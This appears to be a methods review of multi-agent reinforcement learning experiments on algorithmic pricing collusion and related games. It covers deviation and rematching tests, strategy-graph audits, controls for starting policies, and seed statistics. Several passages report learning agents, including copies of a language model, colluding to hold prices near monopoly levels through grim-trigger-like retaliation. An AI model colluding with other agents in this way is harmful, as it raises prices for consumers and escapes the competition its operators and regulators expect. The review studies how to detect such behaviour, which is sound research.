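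In the pricing experiments, the best-response test gave a different result from the forced deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that reactions to a one-period undercut made it unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs of firms. Yet the exact best response would have raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both firms were already playing best responses in only one pair.

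Calvano and colleagues had reported behaviour much closer to equilibrium. In about half of their runs, both firms played best responses at the prices they charged, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation considered only cases where a firm changed one price and then returned to its own policy. This is plausible, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, and choosing the best price at every later step is not a linear problem. Differences in training also explain part of the gap. In five pairs trained until they met the 2020 stopping rule, the average gain from the best response was 10.4 per cent.

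Experimenters usually can't compute an exact solution for large neural networks, so they train a new agent, the challenger, against the frozen policy instead. A challenger that learns to exploit the policy shows that it is exploitable. Failure is weaker evidence, because the challenger may have started from a near-deterministic policy and learned too slowly. Experimenters can make the test more reliable by training several challengers from different starting policies and checking that they can exploit a policy with a known weakness.

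### Pairing policies from separate runs

A rematching test pairs policies from different training runs. It shows whether a policy cooperates with new partners or only with the one it trained with.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran this test on Q-learners choosing from 20 prices. The firms colluded with their training partners but charged roughly competitive prices after rematching. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the change to overfitting, meaning each policy had adapted too closely to one rival. In the larger experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, rematching lowered an index of collusion from 0.669 to 0.134, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The index fell just as far when the two firms came from runs that had settled on the same price, so different price levels did not cause the drop.

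Experimenters can also test a trained policy against a scripted partner whose strategy they know. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired their trained firms with a grim-trigger player that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the firms undercut it, and it never cooperated with them again. Many of these firms had probably encountered that starting situation too rarely in training to learn a good response.

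A policy can fail a rematch even if it has a strategy. Grim trigger and Pavlov both cooperate with copies of themselves, and with each other if the game opens with cooperation. But if the game begins as though both had just defected, grim trigger defects forever while Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting, so Pavlov's payoff averages 0.5 per round and grim trigger's averages 2.5.

Passing does not prove a strategy either, since two policies that always cooperate pass from any starting point. In some settings, Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion survive rematching by showing each firm only its own last price. These firms cannot react when a rival undercuts them, so punishment cannot be what keeps their prices high.

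### Measuring cooperation and robustness together

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) proposes two measures that evaluate a policy beyond its usual play. Paired cooperativeness is the discounted return that each of two policies earns with the other, averaged over all possible starting states. Cooperative robustness is the same calculation for a policy and the opponent's best response to it. If several responses are equally good for the opponent, the calculation uses the one that gives the tested policy the lowest return.

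Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and counting rewards from the first round the players choose, the measures give these values:

| Policy | Return with a copy | Return against its best response | Return of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| Grim trigger | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Pavlov | 29 | 29 | 29 |

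All four policies earned 3 per round in the first table, but their returns differ here because three of the four starting states follow a defection. The results also depend on the payoffs. Luo and colleagues give Pavlov as an example of an exploitable policy, and it would be exploitable here if the payoff for defecting alone were 5 instead of 4. The best response to Pavlov would then be to always defect, and Pavlov's return against the best response would fall from 29 to about 5.

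Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learners on a pricing game and used the two measures to sort the resulting policies. Some policies colluded with their training partner but were easy to exploit, while others colluded and also did well against a best response. The researchers then treated the choice of policy type and learning rate as a game. Two firms each chose a combination and played for 10,000 rounds while continuing to learn, and the researchers looked for equilibria among these choices.

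Luo and colleagues also varied the starting values by rescaling each Q-table without changing the ranking of prices in any state. The highest value matched what full collusion would earn in the optimistic tables and what competition would earn in the pessimistic ones. With optimistic tables, firms earned about 70 per cent of the possible extra profit from collusion in one equilibrium and about 50 per cent in another.

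The researchers also compared conditions by calculating how much of this extra profit each combination earned against a randomly drawn opponent. The best combination earned 41 per cent with optimistic tables, 34 per cent with tables halfway between the extremes and 28 per cent with fully pessimistic ones. The last figure is harder to interpret because the researchers added random exploration in that condition so the policies would still change.

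A shorter game had a similar effect. With optimistic tables but only 3,000 rounds, the best combination earned 33 per cent. The equilibrium moved mostly to robust policies with the lowest learning rate, because firms had less time to recover from being exploited.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among the pretrained pairs. A threat is credible if carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. Retaliation can deter defection without being credible, as it does in tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other would earn 30 by forgiving the defection and 21 by retaliating, assuming both follow tit-for-tat afterwards. The firms may therefore still have retaliated. The lack of evidence for credible threats agrees with the 2020 experiment, in which Calvano and colleagues very rarely saw firms play best responses in every state.

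### Mapping every response

A forced deviation shows one path back to the usual outcome. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, August 2026) proposed examining all such paths at once. A strategy graph has a point for each state and an arrow from each state to the one that follows when both agents choose their preferred actions. For two Pavlov players, the graph has four points, one for each outcome of a round. The two outcomes in which the players acted differently lead to mutual defection, which leads to mutual cooperation. For two unconditional cooperators, every outcome leads directly to mutual cooperation.

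Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for features that punishment should produce:

- **Maximum betweenness** is the largest number of states whose path to the long-run outcome includes the same intermediate state, counting that state itself. It is 3 for the Pavlov pair and 1 for the unconditional cooperators.
- **Attractor in-degree** is the number of states that lead directly to the long-run outcome, including that outcome itself. It is 2 for the Pavlov pair and 4 for the unconditional cooperators.
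- **Average path length** is the average number of steps to the long-run outcome.

They chose these measures by studying all 101 equilibria of a game with three prices, then tested them on 1,800 Q-learning runs with 15 prices and a range of discount factors. Across all runs, an index of collusive profit correlated with maximum betweenness (+0.67), attractor in-degree (−0.67) and average path length (+0.57). Among runs with a discount factor of 0.95, the first two correlations were still clear, at +0.73 and −0.56. At a discount factor of 0.1, where hardly any firms colluded, none of the measures was informative.

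When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired policies from separate runs, the average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Within these rematched pairs, the correlation for maximum betweenness was only +0.06, although the correlation for attractor in-degree was still −0.46. On average, 89 of the 225 states in a rematched pair's graph still led through a single bottleneck, even though the firms mostly priced competitively. A bottleneck can therefore be left over from training with another partner, so finding one does not show that the current pair is colluding.

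The measures do not use the prices themselves, so an auditor does not need to know the competitive price. As a result, however, two agents that always cooperate have the same graph as two that always defect, and the audit cannot detect high prices that no punishment supports. The audit can also fail to detect collusion under grim trigger, because the measures use only the largest connected part of the graph. Under grim trigger, mutual cooperation is cut off from the other states, which all lead to mutual defection. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the audit classified as competitive contained a collusive outcome cut off in this way. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that Q-learning rarely produced such policies.

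### The same tests before training

These tests can show that a policy retaliates, resists exploitation or cooperates with strangers, but not that training produced the behaviour, because the starting policy may already have behaved that way. Experimenters therefore have to run the same tests on the starting policy and compare the results.

A forced-deviation test run only on the trained agent can overstate how much retaliation the agent learned. Suppose a trained agent cooperates with probability 0.97 after mutual cooperation and 0.10 after its partner alone defected, a drop of 87 percentage points. If the untrained agent's probabilities were 0.90 and 0.20, the drop was already 70 points, and training added only 17.

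The comparison can also strengthen the evidence that a behavior was learned. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, each firm's table began with the same values in every state, so an untrained firm that did not explore would charge the same price whatever its rival did. The price cuts that followed a forced deviation must therefore have developed during training, whether or not they were punishments. The return to the old price does not by itself show learning, because two untrained firms would also return to their old price immediately.

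Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared trained pairs of agents with untrained pairs that had random Q-tables. After a forced deviation, the random pairs returned to their old prices in 70.4 per cent of trials, compared with 99.2 per cent for the trained pairs. The random pairs took about 14 periods to return, and the trained pairs took 5. Among the trials that did return, long-run prices were well above the competitive level in 68 per cent of cases for random pairs and 94 per cent for trained pairs. Much of what looks like stable collusion can therefore appear without any learning.

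A language model may retaliate even before reinforcement learning begins. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 mini set prices without changing its weights. It chose the competitive price from most starting states when it had no record of earlier play, but two copies earned close to the monopoly profit when given a record of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict their opponent's strategy. Most of the strategies the researchers saw in language models resembled grim trigger. If reinforcement learning began from such a policy, a test for punishment would detect it before the first update.

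Luo and colleagues estimated these starting policies by asking the model for a price 16 times in each state. This shows roughly what the model usually chooses but can easily miss rare choices. An action with a probability of 1 per cent would be missing from about 85 per cent of such sets of 16 answers.

Rematching tests also need a comparison with the starting policy. Two agents trained from the same pretrained model with different seeds have not trained together, but they share a starting policy. If they cooperate when paired, two copies of the pretrained model might have cooperated without further training.

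Agents that nearly always cooperate seldom reach the states that follow a defection, so training often changes their responses in those states the least. If a test forces one agent to defect and another retaliates, the retaliation may be almost the same response the starting policy would have given. Even a response that differs from the untrained policy's does not prove that the agent learned to retaliate because retaliation increased its reward, since updates to a neural network from common situations can also change its responses to rare ones.

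## Designing experiments that separate the start from learning

Behavioural tests show what a trained policy does, but to find out whether training produced that behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the starting policy and the learning separately. The controls below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and each guards against a particular mistake.

### Before any training

The first step is to record the probability of every action, including invalid answers, in every situation an agent can meet. This reveals starting policies that are nearly deterministic, and those that look moderate on average but respond to some outcomes in extreme ways. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities from samples. An action that never appears in $n$ answers could still have a probability as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit at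 95 per cent confidence), so it takes about 300 answers per situation to rule out a probability above 1 per cent.

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) found an effect only after they changed how the agents started. They compared eight networks to test whether groups earn more when information has fewer steps to travel. In each group, sixteen copies of a language model searched a 101 by 101 grid for high payoffs over 15 rounds, and each agent saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. With the default prompt, they found no such effect (p = 0.62). But 7,677 of the 7,680 opening choices were the exact centre of the grid, so at first the agents had nothing to learn from their neighbours. When one extra sentence told the agents to pick the first cell at random, payoffs rose by 9.4 points out of 100 and the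 network effect appeared (p = 0.003). These agents adapted through the history in their prompts, not through changes to their weights, but a narrow start can hide an effect in reinforcement learning in the same way.

The second step is to let the untrained policies play each other for as long as the trained ones will, so that training isn't credited with an outcome that was there from the beginning. A table of probabilities does not show that outcome directly. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a model the labels I and X, it cooperated with probability 0.12 in the opening round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.33 on average over its five prompts. Two untrained copies of that model playing each other would cooperate in about 36 per cent of choices over 20 rounds, three times the opening rate.

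The untrained match also shows which situations arise in play. A shaper's prompt contains a running tally with too many possible values to list, so the experimenter can record the shaper's action probabilities for the tallies that occur in these games.

### Rewards that carry no information

The third control repeats the training with uninformative rewards, because updates can change a policy even when it learns nothing about the game. Clipping can make the policy more deterministic, and random drift can push it towards either action. A simple way to make the rewards uninformative is to shuffle those for valid actions within each batch before the update, which preserves their average and spread but breaks their link to the actions. Penalties for invalid answers should stay attached to those answers, so that the control agents also learn to give valid ones. If the outcome of interest appears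 as often with shuffled rewards as with real ones, the payoffs did not produce it.

The control has to begin from the same start as the main experiment. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* with two checkpoints from different points in one language model's pretraining. They trained both on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards and starting adapter weights. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average, and the earlier one gained 2.9. The prompt also affects the result. Another checkpoint, trained with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, reached up to 68.5 per cent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23 per cent without it.

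One or two control runs are not enough. When Mao and colleagues trained the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points, but one run went from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. An experimenter who saw only that run would greatly overestimate the typical gain.

### Swapping and matching

Next, the experimenter exchanges the players' roles and their action labels, in case either gives one player an advantage. Suppose a new learning rule wins 90 per cent of Chicken runs against a naive learner, but only 30 per cent after the two players exchange labels. The average is 60 per cent, so the rule adds about 10 points to an even 50 per cent, and the labels add or subtract about 30. With only the first arrangement, the experimenter would have credited all 40 points to the rule. The experimenter should also exchange the meanings of the two labels within each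 player's prompt, to detect a preference for one letter regardless of what it stands for.

The fifth control is to match the starts across learning rules, so that a difference in the start is not mistaken for a difference in the rule. The baseline should have the same weights, prompt, labels, step size and clipping range as the treatment. For ShapeLLM, the baseline would be a naive learner that sees the same whole-trial tally as the shaper and learns at the same rate. Piche and colleagues came close to this by setting the weight of their opponent-shaping term to zero and keeping the rest of the training the same.

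Matching initial behaviour alone is not enough for a neural network. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints that both solved 3.5 per cent of their problems before training. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. The debate over random rewards also remains open partly because, as *Checking the Checkers* notes, the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

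Experimenters can go further and reuse the same seeds under both rules. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out when this helps. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the results under the two rules and $\rho$ is the correlation between results that share a seed, then with $n$ seeds the estimated difference has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

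Sharma ran a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both, and estimated that the policy lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95 per cent interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed leads to the same basin of attraction with or without the policy, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the variation between seeds.

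Pairing may help less in the games discussed here. If all runs begin from one pretrained model, a shared seed fixes little more than the random draws, and the two runs diverge once their policies differ. If the paired outcomes are negatively correlated, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Another drawback is that when the outcome is yes or no, a two-sided sign test needs at least six pairs to reach p < 0.05. Five pairs that all favour the treatment give p = 0.06.

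### A range of starts, with and without extra exploration

A result from one start is weak evidence about others, so the next step is to sweep a grid of starts, as Shcherbinin and colleagues did for the Stag Hunt. The grid should include near-deterministic policies, because learning slows most there. A grid with a uniform spacing of 0.05 has no points between 0 and 0.05. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 cover the range better because they are almost evenly spaced in logits.

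A full grid is impractical in a repeated game. Two agents with one round of memory have ten probabilities in total, and testing five levels of each would require almost 10 million starts. An experimenter can instead shift all of an agent's probabilities together, which reduces the grid to 25 combinations for two agents. A random sample of other starts can then be added.

Changing the labels adjusts a language model's starting policy only in rough steps. Adding a constant to one label's logit is more exact, but it shifts the probabilities in every situation at once. For example, the shift that raises the I/X model's opening cooperation probability from 0.12 to 0.50 also raises its highest cooperation probability in any situation from 0.75 to 0.96. The experimenter therefore has to record all the probabilities again after each shift.

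When opposite starts lead to nearly the same outcome, the learning process is a good explanation for that outcome. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) trained an algorithm to send messages, starting either with messages that revealed nothing or with messages that revealed everything. Final welfare, on a scale where 1 is the best possible, ranged from 0.980 to 0.995 after the first start and from 0.985 to 0.997 after the second.

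In other games, the effect of the start depends on the learning rule. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) compares four rules in games where one player has private information and sends a signal to the other. All four converged reliably in games with a single equilibrium in which the signal reveals the information and any player who deviates does strictly worse. In games with several equilibria where the signal reveals nothing, three of the rules converged only partially or in a way that depended on the start, while PPO still converged reliably, a difference that a comparison from one start could have missed.

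Extra exploration, such as an entropy bonus, should be a separate condition applied to both the baseline and the treatment. Otherwise the experimenter may attribute the effects of exploration to the learning rule. The near-deterministic runs by Garcia Segura and colleagues lacked a baseline with the same bonus. Optimistic Q-tables raise the same problem. Garrido-Merchán argues that optimistic starting values are best understood as a way to select an equilibrium, not as an improvement in learning. On that view, they are a treatment themselves, and a comparison is unfair if only one side has them.

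*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) separately varies the starting values and the amount of exploration in a bargaining game between agents with value tables, reusing the same 1,000 seeds. The starting values still made a material difference after two million rounds. The paper also warns that changing the exploration temperature changes the equilibrium that noisy players should reach, so the experimenter has to recalculate the benchmark for each temperature.

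### The factorial comparison

A factorial design crosses these conditions, so that every learning rule runs from every start. It can then measure an interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of the rule changes with the start. For two rules and two starts, with $Y$ as the average result, the interaction is

$$\bigl(Y_{\text{new},1}-Y_{\text{old},1}\bigr)-\bigl(Y_{\text{new},2}-Y_{\text{old},2}\bigr)$$

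If this is zero, the new rule helps equally from both starts. The Chicken experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues provide values for five of the six cells in such a table, each giving the first player's average payoff per round.

| Opponent's labels | Plain naive learner | Naive learner with tally | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and G (original) | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| N and M (alternative) | Not reported | 1.00 | 2.99 |

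The shaper's advantage over the naive learner with a tally is 0.38 with the original labels and 1.99 with the alternative ones, so the interaction is −1.61. Almost all of this comes from the naive learner, whose payoff fell by 1.60 when the labels changed, while the shaper's hardly changed. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because no player can average more than 3 in this game, so a shaper could add at most 0.40 to a baseline of 2.60.

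The empty cell limits what one can conclude about the tally. With the original labels, the player with the tally earned 0.60 more than a plain learner. With the alternative labels, the player with the tally earned 1.00, but there is no plain learner's score to compare it with. If plain learners also earned 1.00, the tally made no difference and only the labels mattered. If they earned 2.00, the tally lowered the player's earnings. The shaper's total advantage over a plain learner in that row is unknown for the same reason, and could be anything from zero to 1.99.

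An effect can be significant with one start and not with another even when the difference between the two effects is not significant. In experiments by He and colleagues, agents with the default start lost 0.41 points for each additional step of average distance in the network, and agents with the random start lost 1.37. The standard errors are 0.82 and 0.46, so the difference of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.94 if the two sets of games are independent, which gives p = 0.31. Averaging the games within each network first, as the researchers also did, gives p = 0.07. The random start clearly raised payoffs, but the evidence that it changed the effect of the network is weaker than the two separate p-values suggest.

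Full designs take a lot of computing time. Five starts, two rules, two levels of exploration and 20 seeds make 400 runs. Piche and colleagues report six hours per run for their Prisoner's Dilemma, so 400 runs would take 2,400 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Their negotiation game with messages would need eight times as much processor time. Most experimenters will have to choose between more seeds and more starts.

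### Why more seeds may not mean more starts

Changing the seed usually doesn't change a language model's starting policy, though researchers often assume it does. The assumption is partly true of small networks trained from scratch. Most experimenters train language models through low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to the model's existing weights. One matrix starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the product is zero and the adapter changes nothing at first. Every run from the same model and prompt therefore begins with the same action probabilities. In the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, the seed could also change the layer that predicts returns, which affects early updates but not the starting policy.

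If an experimenter uses $m$ starts and $k$ seeds for each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{start}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{mk}$$

Running more seeds from each start reduces only the error that comes from randomness in learning. Suppose a method succeeds in 95 per cent of runs from half of all starts and in 5 per cent from the other half, so that its average success rate is 50 per cent. One hundred seeds from a single start would give a success rate near either 95 or 5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Twenty starts with five seeds each would estimate the average with a standard error of about 10 points, and 100 starts with one seed each would reduce that to 5.

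In the case study's Stag Hunt experiment, all five shaper runs played stag, compared with one of ten naive runs. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.002 for this difference, so chance during training is a poor explanation. But the test cannot rule out that the shaper runs played stag more often because the start they shared was more favourable.

Papers do not always make clear which kinds of randomness their seeds cover. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) is unusually explicit: its seeds changed the initial weights but not the order of the training data, and it describes the resulting spread as a lower bound. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of multi-agent learning, trained one policy per method from a single shared random draw, tested each policy in 100 unseen environments, and describes its comparisons as conditional on that draw. Likewise, testing the policies from five training runs in 100 games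 each still gives only five observations of training.

The correct unit of analysis is whatever the experimenter varied. When He and colleagues analysed data from human groups, treating 232 games as separate observations gave p = 0.010 for the effect of the network, but averaging the games within each of the eight networks gave p = 0.082. In a study of how action labels affect learning, each pair of labels counts as one observation, however many seeds it receives.

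### When runs end in one of two places

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, a run usually ends at one of two equilibria, so the average across runs, such as 2.00 for the plain Chicken learners, does not describe a typical run. The usual interval around the average also works badly. For the naive learner with a tally, it was 2.60 ± 0.76, which extends to 3.36 in a game whose highest payoff is 3. For the same learner facing the alternative labels, it was 1.00 ± 0.00 because all five runs gave the same result, but a sixth run could differ.

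Counting runs is clearer. The learner with the tally reached its preferred equilibrium in four of five runs. If the tally made no difference, the two players would be interchangeable and each would win half the time. The learner with the tally would then win at least four of five runs with probability 6/32, or 0.19. The exact 95 per cent interval for its true win rate is 0.28 to 0.99. Five wins out of five would be stronger evidence, but the interval would still start at 0.48.

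Fisher's exact test gives the following results for the Chicken experiments:

| Comparison | Runs won by the first player | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Tally against plain learner, original labels | 4 of 5 and 5 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Shaper against plain learner, original labels | 5 of 5 and 5 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Shaper against tally, original labels | 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Tally, original against alternative labels | 4 of 5 and 0 of 5 | 0.048 |
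| Shaper against tally, alternative labels | 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The tally's apparent advantage was not distinguishable from chance, even before the control. The effect of changing the labels is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Results from the original labels alone provide little evidence for the shaper, because naive learners often win there anyway, and results from the alternative labels provide much more. A control chosen to disadvantage the treatment can therefore be more informative than extra runs from a favourable start.

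Larger samples narrow these intervals quickly. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds per method and used Wilson intervals, a common alternative to the exact ones. The Wilson interval for the true success rate is 92.9 to 100 per cent when all 50 seeds succeed, compared with 57 to 100 per cent when all of five runs do. An experimenter needs roughly 20 to 25 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 50 and 90 per cent.

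Small samples can also mislead in reinforcement learning more generally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a finding by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) that comparisons based on five runs per task on a set of Atari games made a useless change look beneficial more than half the time. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95 per cent interval shrank from about 90 per cent of the average score at two seeds to 40 per cent at three and 22 per cent at five. On two tasks the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20, because the first runs happened to agree. Early runs often agree when there are two possible outcomes. If 80 per cent of runs end at one equilibrium and the rest at another, the first three will all end at the same one about half the time.

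A few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times with different seeds and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, but the interval for that estimate ran from 2.3 to 27.7.

The newest advice is in *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a collection of lessons from training language models. It calculates that if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, an experimenter needs 16 seeds per condition to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Games with two equilibria are noisier. In Chicken, the standard deviation between runs can reach 1 on a scale from 1 to 3, and by the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.5 in average payoff then takes about 63 seeds per condition.

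Some standard ways of summarizing runs don't suit these games. According to the economics survey, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. Suppose 16 of 20 Stag Hunt runs end with stag, worth 4, and four with hare, worth 1. The ordinary mean is 3.4, but the interquartile mean is 4.0, the same as if every run had ended with stag. Average learning curves can also mislead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the median agent's curve can be far more erratic than the average curve.

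The main result should be the share of runs that reach each equilibrium, with an uncertainty interval, and runs that never settle should be counted separately. Shcherbinin and colleagues define a similar measure, the probability of being inside the basin of a chosen equilibrium after a fixed number of updates. Average payoffs are still useful within each group of runs. For example, they can show that a shaper exploits its opponent in most rounds but not all.

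### Which starts to average over

One may object that the start is part of the system. A company deploys a language model with particular weights and a particular prompt, so the model's behaviour from any other start is of no practical interest. Piche and colleagues found that the required answer format affected their models' behaviour, and they settled on one format. They cite advice from Sclar and colleagues (2024) that developers who build on language models may reasonably choose a single format that works.

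The objection is sound if the claim concerns a deployed agent. The experimenter should then fix the agent's start and vary whatever will vary in use, such as its partners, their starting policies and the wording of the situations it faces. Averaging over starts the agent will never have would only make the result less informative about that agent. But if the claim is that the agent *learned* to cooperate, the experiment still needs the untrained match and the uninformative rewards.

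A claim about an algorithm, such as "This rule leads agents to cooperate", covers agents that other people will train from other starts, so a result from one model and one prompt is a sample of one. The experimenter has to state which starts the claim covers and draw a sample from them. Any choice of starts affects the result. In the Stag Hunt that Panageas and Piliouras analysed, some starts in an even spread lead to stag, but none near 50/50 do.

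A method's overall success rate can depend heavily on how the starting policies are weighted. Suppose a method succeeds in 95 per cent of runs from moderate starts but only 20 per cent from near-deterministic ones. Its overall success rate is 91 per cent if near-deterministic starts make up 5 per cent of the sample, and 57.5 per cent if they make up half. Publishing the rate for each start lets readers apply the weights that fit their own agents. For a safety claim, such as resistance to exploitation, the worst start may matter more than any average, since an adversary may be able to choose the prompt.
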